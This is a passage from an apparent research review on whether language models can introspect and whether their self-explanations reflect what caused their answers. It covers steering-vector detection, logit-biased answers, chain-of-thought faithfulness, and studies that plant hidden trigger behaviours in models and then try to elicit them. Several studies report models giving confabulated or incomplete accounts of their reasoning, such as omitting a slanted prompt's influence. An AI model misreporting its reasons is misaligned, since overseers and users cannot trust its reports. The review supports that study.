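The improvement after a restart is harder to explain this way. With the vector still on, continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest may come from internal resistance to the vector, or the words of a correction may be a stronger cue than other on-topic text.

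### Whether injection just makes a model say yes

An injected vector might make a model less certain of everything, or more inclined to agree, and either effect could look like detection. *Introspection or entropy?* reports that in open models, injection raises the score for "yes" even on questions like "Is the Earth flat?" Lindsey had tested for this with unrelated questions whose answer is no, and found no increase in yes answers.

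Both findings could hold for the same model. Suppose "no" scores 10 points above "yes" on the flat-Earth question but only 5 above on the question about injected thoughts, and the vector adds 6 points to "yes" on both. The probability of "yes" then rises from 0.00005 to 0.018 on the first question and from 0.007 to 0.73 on the second. The model would still deny that the Earth is flat but would seem to have noticed the injection. A good control therefore has to compare the scores themselves, or use questions that the model is about equally likely to answer "yes" without the vector.

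Lederman and Mahowald asked their two models both ordinary questions and questions that resembled the real test. On ordinary questions, injection at the middle layers mostly favoured "no", which counts against a general push towards "yes" in these models. But the questions that resembled the real test produced false reports. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it could feel hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported real injections at the same layer more often than it made either false claim, so a tendency to accept strange claims explains some of the detections but probably not all.

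Lederman and Mahowald also showed Qwen a transcript and asked whether the model in it had received an injection. For many of the layers where they applied the vector, Qwen said yes about as often as it did when asked about itself. For other layers it said yes much less often, which they first took as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later lost confidence in this because the transcript made the prompt much longer, and when they put the question about Qwen itself into an equally long prompt, its detection rate fell too. When they asked a short question about another model, a gap often remained, but it was smaller.

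Uncertainty probably also explains part of the effect. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that injection barely changed answers to clear factual questions, but raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Still, the concept vectors that Gemma most often detected pointed towards words like "facts" and away from words like "confused", which would be odd if confusion were the main cause. Macar and colleagues also cite work by Victor Godet in which a model detected injections more often than chance on a task with no yes-or-no answer.

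### What is in the vector

The experimenter chooses the name of an injected concept, but what the vector contains depends on what the experimenter subtracted. Lindsey subtracted the average activations for other words, while Pearson-Vogel and colleagues contrasted requests to talk about a concept with requests to talk about anything.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for food and one for solidity, and "bread" is (3, 2). Subtracting an average of (1, 2) for names of objects leaves (2, 0), which represents only food. Subtracting an average of (1, 0) for abstract nouns instead leaves (2, 2), which represents food and solidity equally. If the model then reported a thought about "something solid", it would be partly right, but a judge looking for "bread" would mark it wrong.

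The subtraction could also create false detections. If an experimenter subtracts the same average from every concept, all the vectors may share a component, and the model might react only to that. A component meaning roughly "somebody has asked about a word" might even explain the apples, since it would make the model more likely to name a typical word.

One of Macar and colleagues' experiments bears on this, though they designed it to test whether detection depends on a single direction. They steered Gemma with the difference between two concept vectors, which cancels whatever the experimenter subtracted from both: (a − m) − (b − m) = a − b. For pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, it detected both a − b and its opposite, b − a, in 23.3% of cases. A shared component can't explain those detections because the subtraction removes it, and a push towards "yes" can't explain them because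 two opposite vectors can't both point that way.

This objection applies more strongly to naming the injected concept. Lindsey also injected reversed concept vectors, and at a suitable strength Opus 4.1 detected them about as often as the originals. It said they were about "mirror", "home" or "Pennsylvania". Nobody knows what a reversed vector represents, so these answers can't be checked, though Lindsey suspects they are confabulations.

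### Telling an injection from a strange prompt

An injection puts a model into an unusual state, so a model that detects only "something unusual" will pass Lindsey's test. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) checked for this by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials.

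The researchers then let the models choose between an altered prompt, an injection and no interference. Llama still tended to choose an injection, and Qwen usually chose no interference. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test may reflect sensitivity to anything irregular.

The instruction about an obsession was visible in the prompt, so a model could have answered correctly without introspection. These failures may therefore have more to do with a preference for one option, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge in some cases. But the failures show that when one of these models reports an injected thought, the cause may be an ordinary sentence in the prompt.

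Singh and colleagues also object that accuracy alone cannot establish introspection in the strong sense. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grew too large might detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's own state. This distinction matters for theories of self-knowledge, but such a rule would still help someone trying to catch forced answers. It would reduce confabulation only if the model used the rule's output when giving its reasons.

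### Knowing what the interference did

Even a model that notices and names an injected concept may be wrong about where it came from. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a plain grey image and asked it to report separately what it saw and what thought, if any, somebody had injected. Gemma listed the injected concept as something it saw in 22.7% of trials at the injection strength that worked best, and in 51% at twice that strength. When the researchers injected a concept at the part of the input representing the picture, Gemma described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra.

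When the picture showed an object unrelated to the injected thought, Gemma's detection rate fell from 44.7% to 15.3%, and the rate at which it correctly reported and named the thought fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. In most of the language experiments, the model has little to do except look for an injected thought. A model answering a real question is more like Gemma with the picture, because it has other content to process, so the simpler tests probably overestimate detection rates in ordinary use.

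Gemma also made the opposite mistake. With a reworded prompt and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects. It attributed its own associations, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog, to the experimenter.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can detect that interference changed its answer, which it would need to do to explain a forced output. An experimenter could test this by steering a model on two-choice questions, with a vector just strong enough to flip about half its answers, then asking it whether anything had interfered and whether it would otherwise have answered differently. Unsteered runs on the same questions would show which answers the vector had flipped, and so which replies were correct. If the model could detect only that something had interfered, it would report a changed answer about as often whether or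 not the vector had flipped it.

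## Does confabulation under force discredit ordinary explanations?

Almost nobody who asks a chatbot for its reasons has tampered with its answer first. Experiments on forced outputs matter to such a user only if they reveal something about explanations in general. The argument that they do has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When an experimenter forces an answer, the reasons the model gives did not cause it.
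2. Those explanations look like the ones the model gives for ordinary answers.
3. The same process produces both.
4. So an ordinary explanation is little evidence of what caused the answer.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers has made a similar argument about people. According to Andreotta's *Confabulation and Introspection* (2020), Carruthers takes choice blindness, split-brain patients and related cases to show that people learn about their own beliefs and intentions by interpretation, as they learn about anyone else's. Some replies to Carruthers also apply to models.

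### Whether the stated reasons caused the answer

We can be most confident that the stated reasons played no part when a logit bias forces the output. Under other kinds of influence, the stated reasons sometimes do affect the answer. For example, a professor's opinion changed which arguments some models wrote, and those arguments then helped change the answer.

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, raises a more general objection, based on the distinction between the consideration a person acts on and whatever made it seem a good one. In his example, Professor Moody believes he marks purely on merit, but his moods affect his marking. One day he marks an essay down because a reference to Julio Iglesias strikes him as pedestrian, though in a better mood he might have found it imaginative. On Sandis's view, Moody's reason is still that the reference was pedestrian, and his mood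 only explains why he thought so. Similarly, the position of the stockings may have made one pair seem smoother, and shoppers may then have chosen it for its smoothness. Like Bortolotti's Sylvia, they would have given their actual reason even though they were wrong about the stockings.

Sandis shows only that the shoppers could have acted on the reasons they gave. A shopper who reached for the right-hand pair and thought of smoothness only when the interviewer asked did not act on smoothness. For models, the objection is stronger for some interventions than for others. A steering vector or a slanted prompt can make a model treat some fact as a reason to choose B before it answers. A logit bias does not supply such a reason, because it selects B regardless of how the model interpreted the prompt.

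### Justification or cause

A "why" question can ask for a person's reason or for the cause of what they did, and Sandis accuses Nisbett and Wilson of confusing the two. Sandis's example is BSE (mad cow disease), which can be the reason for a cow's death without being the cow's reason for dying. Sarkar similarly points out that people rarely mention psychological or neurological mechanisms when they explain their behaviour, and that their explanations still serve everyday purposes well. A model that treats a "why" question as a request for arguments, and gives good ones, has done what the user asked.

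Even if this objection shows that the model made no error, it doesn't make the model's explanation good evidence of what caused its answer. A user who wants to know whether the professor's remark swayed the model can't find out from a sound argument for B. If models usually answer "why" questions with justifications, that is another reason to think their explanations reveal little about causes.

Listeners also tend to expect a stated reason to be the real one. *Why Did You Really Do It?* (2021) gives the example of someone who says she chose philosophy out of love of knowledge, when she was really moved by a desire for status. It suggests that many of us would think her less than rational, or insincere if she knew her real motive, even though love of knowledge is a good reason to study philosophy.

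Sandis thinks the shoppers might have answered differently if the interviewer had asked about underlying influences instead of reasons. But Nisbett and Wilson did ask about the effect of position, and virtually everyone denied it. Sandis responds by wondering exactly how they worded the question.

### Whether forced explanations look ordinary

The best human evidence that confabulation discredits ordinary explanations comes from choice blindness. In their 2006 study, Johansson and colleagues collected 228 explanations of real choices between faces and 163 explanations of choices that had been swapped without the person noticing. They compared how often various kinds of words appeared in the two sets, and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method for comparing the meanings of texts. They found very few differences between the sets.

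In *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) reply to Carruthers that people who confabulate often sound unsure. In one experiment, people accepted stronger electric shocks because they blamed their symptoms on a pill. When asked why they had taken so much, a typical participant began, "Gee, I don't really know". People who have acted on a hypnotic suggestion typically start the same way. The split-brain patient Joe drew a saw with his left hand after his left hemisphere had seen only a hammer. When Gazzaniga asked him why, he said he didn't know. People are rarely this hesitant about their current thoughts, so Fiala and Nichols suspect that a different mechanism produces the confabulations.

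They acknowledge that these are anecdotes and that someone should run controlled studies. Joe's reply is also a poor example of a hesitant confabulation, because he didn't offer a reason. Although some confabulations are hesitant, raters in the original face experiment found that people sounded as certain about swapped choices as about real ones.

Models are just as inconsistent. Claude usually called "bread" an accident, and some steered models deliberated at unusual length. But models also deliberated longer when steering had failed to change their answer, and they sometimes disowned text because it was harmful or out of place, not because it was someone else's. A disavowal or obvious hesitation is a warning sign for users, but fluency doesn't rule out a problem.

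The resemblance between confabulated and ordinary explanations matters less than the argument suggests. How far to trust ordinary explanations depends on how often they are false, which the resemblance alone can't establish. Shopkeepers accept banknotes even though a good forgery looks like a real one, because few banknotes are forged.

### Illusions and normal sight

Researchers choose interventions that will make the model's usual reasons wrong, so the error rate in these cases needn't apply to others. Psychologists likewise use visual illusions because they fool people. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal if the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People use the same eyes and brain to cross the road, and they don't conclude from the illusion that sight is unreliable.

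The analogy has limits. Anyone can check the lines with a ruler, and people have a lifetime of evidence that their sight is mostly accurate. Nobody has a comparable record for models' explanations of themselves, so there is less reason to treat the forced cases as exceptions.

Some kinds of forcing are also much closer to normal use than an illusion is to normal seeing. Users slant their prompts all the time, and models often leave the slanted remark's influence out of their explanations even though the remark is in the conversation. When a logit bias forces a token, nothing the model can consult would reveal the bias. Omissions about slanted prompts therefore threaten ordinary explanations more than anything a model says about a logit bias, even though the bias is the more dramatic intervention.

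### Whether the same process produces both

In an ordinary answer, the model's output usually matches what it was about to produce. A report that draws on the cached state could then be right because of what is stored there, and go wrong only when an experimenter has made the two differ. Models do seem able to use this information, since replacing the results stored for a question changed whether Llama accepted an answer as its own. But the experimenters asked the model whether the answer was its own, which is an easier question than why it gave that answer, just as a person can know that they were about to say "haggis" without knowing what made them think of it.

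In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether different processes produce accurate and inaccurate reports. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for a hundred fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had hidden weights for five features, such as price and noise, and the training examples showed only which option the character preferred. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how heavily it weighted each feature and compared its answers with the weights they inferred from its choices.

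| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's choices and the hidden weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the model's reports and its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately report what its choices depended on, and it learned to do so without any training on reports. Smaller Qwen3 models trained in the same way learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately. When the researchers trained only the first 10 to 20 of the 40 layers of one of these models, its reports became much more accurate. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be stored in early enough layers for the parts of the model that produce reports to use it.

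Atkinson and colleagues then added a small trainable component to the early and late versions and taught each pair a new character. For 32 such pairs, they measured which parts of the component mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The average similarity between these two patterns was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When they switched on only the parts most important for one task and tested the other, the inaccurate models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the accurate ones to recover the same share of the component's effect.

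So two reports in the same format can come from different processes, one of which shares more with the decision than the other. The premise that one process produces both is therefore false, at least for these models. This doesn't tell a user which kind of report they are reading, because the two groups' scores overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say their method distinguishes groups, not individual models.

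The choice and the report were in separate conversations, so the model had no cached record of a particular decision and was describing a standing preference. That kind of self-knowledge could be accurate for ordinary answers but useless for a forced one, which goes against what the model would normally prefer.

Language models can also confabulate when nobody has forced their output. Barez and colleagues describe research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Part of its method resembled a lookup table, with internal features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. This question was about method, and a model's explanations might be more accurate when it is asked which facts in a prompt it relied on.

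### A model has little reason to suspect tampering

It may seem unfair to expect a model to mention interference that almost never happens. Take the earlier model, which answered B with probability 0.12 normally and 0.95 under a logit bias. Suppose that somebody tampers with one conversation in a thousand, and that the model knows everything in its own cached state and finds that it has answered B. The chance that there was a bias is then

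(0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.12) ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. Even this perfectly informed model should conclude that it probably sampled B by chance.

The model could still report that it had leaned towards A, even if it didn't suspect tampering. Because tampering is rare, the model can be excused for not naming it as the cause, but that doesn't justify making up a different one.

The rarity of outside interference also favours ordinary explanations, because a model that simply assumes its answers reflect its own assessment of the question will usually be correct.

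### Right only by luck

A critic can reply that such a model is right only by luck. If it would cite the same reason no matter what caused its answer, it is correct only when that reason happens to be the cause. Atkinson and colleagues call a model "a correct confabulator" if it reports accurately without drawing on the process it describes.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people's reports would be accurate when the true cause was noticeable and seemed likely to produce the response. Similarly, a model that always cites the most plausible reason could be right most of the time, and not merely by luck, if the real causes are usually the plausible ones. But an outsider could make the same guess, so the user would learn nothing by asking the model in particular.

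Chacón Sartori found a similar pattern in a model's explanations of its successes. In one task, the model chose settings for a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Of its choices, 72% improved performance, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measured changes. It attributed a speed-up of about 1% in one program to fewer cache misses (failed look-ups in the processor's fast memory), although the miss rate had stayed at about 22.2%. In a second task, the model adjusted how a neural network was learning and could see the relevant measurements directly. In that task, 90% of its explanations matched and 60% of its choices helped.

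These explanations are about why a program ran faster, not why the model chose a setting. The model may well have chosen the setting because it predicted fewer cache misses. If so, it was right about its reason for the choice even though it was wrong about how the setting would affect the computer. The 41% therefore doesn't measure self-knowledge, though it does show that an action can succeed for reasons other than the ones the model gives.

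The model may also work out its reasons by considering the question again, which falls between direct access and guesswork. Whatever favoured A the first time will probably favour it again, since the model is the same. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes research by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Singh and colleagues note that the first model could have done this by simulating its own response. The advantage isn't universal, since in another study models' judgements about grammar tracked their own word probabilities no better than they tracked other models'.

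If a model explains an answer by self-simulation, meaning that it considers the question again, its explanation would be at least partly sensitive to the real causes of ordinary answers, so correct explanations wouldn't just be luck. But considering the question again cannot reproduce the effect of a logit bias, or of a steering vector that the experimenter has since removed. Forced cases would therefore make self-simulation look less reliable than it normally is.

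### How much an explanation should change a user's mind

Suppose a user thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that some reason, R, caused the model's answer. If R was the cause, the model's explanation cites R with probability 0.9. If R was not the cause, it still cites R with probability 0.8, which is the false-citation rate. When the explanation cites R, the user's belief should become

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.54 / 0.86 ≈ 0.63

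The explanation has hardly changed anything. With a lower false-citation rate, the same explanation would be much better evidence:

| Probability of citing R when R was not the cause | Belief that R was the cause, after the model cites it |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 0.05 | 0.96 |

In the top row, the model cites R equally often whether or not R was the cause, so the explanation has no value as evidence. The user can still be fairly confident that R was the cause, but only because they already were before asking. A stated reason can therefore be probably true even when the explanation provides little evidence for it. At a false-citation rate of 0.8, the stated reason is still more likely than not to be the real one.

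An explanation that omits R can be more informative than one that mentions it. With the original numbers, the omission lowers the user's belief from 0.6 to 0.43, because the user would expect a model that cites R so readily to cite it here.

Experiments on forced outputs measure how often models give false reasons under interference. They show that ordinary explanations are weak evidence only if the false-citation rate is about as high without interference. It could be much lower if models can consult a stored intention or simulate themselves in ordinary cases. The false-citation rate for a particular reason R is also different from the overall rate of confabulation. A model might confabulate every time R is not the cause but cite R only a quarter of the time, because it spreads its confabulations evenly over four reasons. If it still cited R with probability 0.9 when R was the cause, the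 user's belief would rise to 0.84.

### Sarkar, Barez and the defenders of partial introspection

Sarkar's position implies that the two citation rates differ only by coincidence, because a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. Sarkar applies this even when a user asks for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt. The argument is about how models are built, so it doesn't depend on forced cases. Sarkar still thinks self-explanations can help users evaluate an answer, as long as nobody mistakes them for a report of what happened inside the model.

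Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, it said yes. ChatGPT's false answer was about the law rather than its own reasons, so the example illustrates misplaced trust better than confabulation. Sarkar's view also does not easily explain the later version of Atkinson and colleagues' model, which is unlikely to have guessed randomly generated weights that were never stated in its training.

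Barez and colleagues take the more moderate view that a chain of thought may be faithful, but nobody should assume so without checking. To call it faithful, they require that the written steps make a difference to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that the explanation include every critical cause. They also require sound reasoning, but they concede that a model can reason badly and report it faithfully, so this requirement seems to be more about good reasoning than faithfulness. They accept that a model may need its written steps to solve difficult problems, which would make those steps real causes of the answer.

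They are concerned that other researchers skip the check. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, 21.7% relied on it as an account of what the model had computed, and among medical papers the figure was 14 out of 35. GPT-4o classified the papers, and a person then reclassified 100 of them. In most disagreements, GPT-4o had attributed stronger claims to the paper than the person had, so the overall figure may be somewhat too high.

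Comsa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that partial introspection is possible. They count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. By this standard, a model can introspect in one report and confabulate in another, so even if it confabulates when its output is forced, its other reports must be judged case by case.

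Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply that a causal link is not enough and that the model must also do better than an outsider with the same text. They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. One model wrote a sentence and judged its own temperature, and other models judged that temperature from the same prompt and sentence. If the other models do as well, the first may just be reading its own sentence as anyone could. Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in studies that asked models to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input words, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels about as well as the models did.

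Whether a model explains its answers more accurately than an outsider could matters for deciding if it has special knowledge of itself. But a user who only wants to know what caused an answer can still use an explanation that an outsider could match, as long as it is accurate more often than the user's own guess. That user could just as well ask another model.

### What the human comparison adds

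People trust one another even though they sometimes confabulate, and some philosophers deny that confabulation should prevent this. Andreotta accepts that people sometimes make false claims about their own minds, but denies that their errors follow the pattern Carruthers needs to show that all self-knowledge is interpretation. *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* traces confabulation to a desire to meet an obligation to be able to explain one's attitudes by giving reasons. If this is right, people confabulate because they feel they ought to know why they hold their attitudes, and they may still often know. A model trained to give satisfying reasons is under similar pressure, whether or not it has anything like that desire.

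Psychologists have had trouble settling this because, as Johansson and colleagues point out, they can't say what a genuine introspective report should look like. But Atkinson and colleagues, working with models, could compare inaccurate reports with ones they knew to be accurate, because they had chosen the models' preferences themselves.

People also don't trust each other on the basis of explanations alone. Barez and colleagues note that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and licences, whereas people often rely on a model's chain of thought without checking it this way. They add that training can teach a model to pursue an objective without writing it down, while people don't normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say.

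For some purposes, it hardly matters what caused a model's answer. Barez and colleagues describe a model that copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check that reasoning and treat the patient correctly. But the doctor also needs to know whether the model will be right about the next patient, and the explanation is misleading about that because the next patient may not resemble anyone in the training data.

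## Testing and training self-explanations

An explanation has implications for how a model would answer other questions, so a user can check it without seeing what caused the answer. If a model's explanation for rejecting a loan is the applicant's low income, a higher income should make approval more likely. Researchers have used such implications to measure how informative explanations are, and some have trained models to give better explanations.

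### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. A second model, the predictor, then guessed what the first would say about a similar patient. It guessed once knowing only the first model's original answer, and once after also reading the explanation. The value of the explanation is the improvement in the predictor's accuracy, divided by the most it could have improved:

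normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a model says that a 45-year-old man does not have heart disease, and gives his age as the reason. A predictor then has to guess the model's answer for a patient who is 65 but otherwise identical. The predictor would probably guess "no" again without the explanation, but might guess "yes" after reading it, which would be right if age decided the model's answer. If the predictor gets 70 of 100 such cases right without explanations and 79 with them, the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. A positive gain doesn't mean every explanation helped, since the explanations may have corrected 15 wrong guesses and made 6 correct ones wrong.

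Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, and every model's explanations helped on average. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. It was lowest for moral dilemmas and highest for diabetes. No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the model's explanations.

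Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to guess wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

A model could also do well on this test without any special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The average gains were still 88% to 95% as large, so most of the benefit came from reasons that an outsider could have supplied. But the models' own explanations were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points better in all five model families, which the researchers attribute to privileged self-knowledge. Some models may have gained this advantage by rereading their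 own reasoning, but the Gemma models had an advantage too, and they don't write any reasoning beforehand.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran the comparison with both human users and models as predictors, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

The test could be applied to forced answers. Suppose a logit bias makes a model say that a patient has heart disease, and the model gives his chest pain as the reason. Without the bias, it says "no" for a similar patient. A predictor would probably guess this second answer wrong with or without the explanation, because the forced answer is itself misleading. But if the model had said that it was leaning towards "no", the predictor could have guessed correctly, so the test would reward the model for disclosing the mismatch.

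### Comparing mentions with effects

Siegel and colleagues warned that a model can inflate its acknowledgement rate by repeating the prompt, and they used a measure that avoids this problem. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. Their score is the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between these two yes-or-no results. It is 1 if the explanations mention exactly the words that changed an answer, and 0 if the mentions are unrelated to whether the answer changed.

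In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer:

| Model's explanations | Mentions when the answer changed | Mentions when it did not | Acknowledgement rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 60 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 60% | 0.28 |
| Wordy | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 90% | 0.19 |
| Copy the whole question | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 100% | no correlation |

The selective model's score is

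φ = (60 × 720 − 40 × 180) / √(100 × 900 × 240 × 760) ≈ 0.28

The acknowledgement rate puts the copying model first, although a reader learns nothing from its explanations. Phi puts the selective model first.

Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger models generally scored higher. Mayne and colleagues saw a clear rise with size in the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among commercial models. Young found that size made almost no difference to whether models acknowledged a cue. Size may therefore help only up to a point.

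Half of the 62 models were base versions that imitated explanations written by people. The base versions did about as well as the versions trained to follow instructions, and the remaining differences came largely from the length of the explanations. This suggests that a model can score well without self-knowledge by naming the words that people would expect to affect the answer, since on commonsense questions those words often do affect it. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing models on questions with several plausible ways to reach an answer.

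The scoring is also crude because it only checks for the inserted word. An explanation that calls the word irrelevant counts as mentioning it, but one that uses a synonym does not.

### Looking for the cause inside the model

A cause could shape an explanation without being named in it. To look for such an influence, Eftekharizadeh examined the activations of small models that had read a sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. In three of the models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of cases where it had resisted the suggestion and 3.1% of cases where it had followed it.

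Researchers often offer three kinds of evidence that a model is using some piece of information. Eftekharizadeh paired each with a control that could show the evidence to be misleading:

- **A few components account for most of the effect.** These components might simply matter for all text, so the control was a random set of similar components. The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, short of the required 2.
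- **Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation.** Any foreign activations might do this, so the control copied them from a run where the expert had endorsed a different option. The effects were almost the same, at 0.194 and 0.189.
- **A direction in the activations shows which option the expert endorsed, and editing along it changes the explanation.** The main control was a direction fitted in the same way after scrambling the labels for the options.

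The results for the third kind of evidence differed between models. The direction identified the expert's option almost perfectly in all of them, but editing along it did very little. The edit had no measurable effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and in Qwen3-8B it had about 0.01% of the effect of changing the option in the prompt. The largest effect, in Llama-3.2-3B, was about 0.28%, and the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of it. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, met the standard on one of two types of edit, but its edits were roughly 3 to 12 times as large as the control edits.

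Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these experiments did not establish a link between the cue and the explanation. A link could still exist, because each edit changed only one position in one layer, and the expert's sentence was still in the prompt, where the model could have read it directly. The edited layer was the one where the expert's option was easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it. Changing the expert's option also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained, so any effect could come from either change.

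Another limit is that Eftekharizadeh assigned the model the expert's option, so some explanations justified an answer the model would have given anyway, while others justified one it had resisted. The analysis combines the two groups because separating them by how the model had responded to the cue could have biased the comparison.

### Teaching models to report their preferences

Researchers can also give a model a preference and check whether it can describe it, as Atkinson and colleagues did with Qwen3-32B. In an earlier study with a similar design, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of characters such as Macbeth, who was buying a flat. The hidden weights were random numbers between −100 and 100. A character with a weight of 80 for ceiling height and −40 for floor area, for example, would like small flats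 with high ceilings.After testing how well the models could report these weights, the researchers trained them further. They showed the models correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table gives the correlations between reported and actual weights:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
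| Trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Also trained on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Untrained preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Untrained preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues know of for people on such tasks is about 0.80. Common sense cannot explain the models' reports, because the weights were random and the original models could not guess them. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because those choices were not in the conversation.

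The last two rows of the table concern preferences that the models already had, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. A model could use common sense to produce both the choice and the report, so a correlation of 0.46 is less impressive. The improvement with training is more interesting, since the training covered only other characters.

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. A model that learned to choose like Macbeth may also have learned to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly without using any information about how it makes its choices.

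### Teaching models what would change their answers

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models on causes found in ordinary use. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

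An automated system searched real user conversations for unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to say whether an edit would change their own response. The trained models became better at this on new cases, including prompts from a different source. They also became better at predicting whether removing a planted hint would change their answer, although their training had not used such hints.

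Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker, mixed results. This is harder than answering a question about a particular edit, which already includes the possible cause. A user who asks "why?" usually needs the model to find the cause as well.

Training on self-reports changes the model, so a report that was correct for the old version could be wrong for the new one. However, according to Tang and colleagues, whose own experiment is described below, the trained models in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reported their own internal state, even though the correct answers used in training came from the original model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) used the results of interpretability experiments as training answers, and found evidence on three types of question that models benefit from access to their own workings.

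### Getting models to report hidden behaviours

A model may have learned a behaviour that it doesn't mention when asked about itself, such as switching to French whenever a rare marker appears. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) built such models and tried to make them report what they had learned. They found a direction for the hidden behaviour by comparing each model's activations on its training data with those on neutral prompts. They then trained a small add-on that kept this direction active while the model answered general questions about itself.

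Across seven hidden behaviours and one control, the method succeeded on an average of 66% of questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method that uses a single add-on for every model. A question counted as a success if any of five replies described the right behaviour. In 29% of all replies, the models described a distinctive behaviour they did not have, compared with 59% under the earlier method.

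The wording of the training examples may have encouraged these false claims. In one example, the model's reply began "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is", which implies that there is something to report, much as "Why did you choose B?" implies that the model chose B.

The correct reports seem to depend on what the model has learned. Early in training, before the French model had fully acquired its habit, at most 8% of questions produced a correct report. Once it had, the figure rose above 50%, although the training data was the same. Some reports described behaviour beyond the training examples. One model had learned only to give wrong answers to trivia questions, but one of its reports read, "On some questions, I tend to say things that are not true." An automated judge found 420 such general reports in 500 replies from this model. This is probably an overcount, since independent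 raters accepted only about 30% of the reports that the judge had classed as general.

### Whether trained reports survive interference

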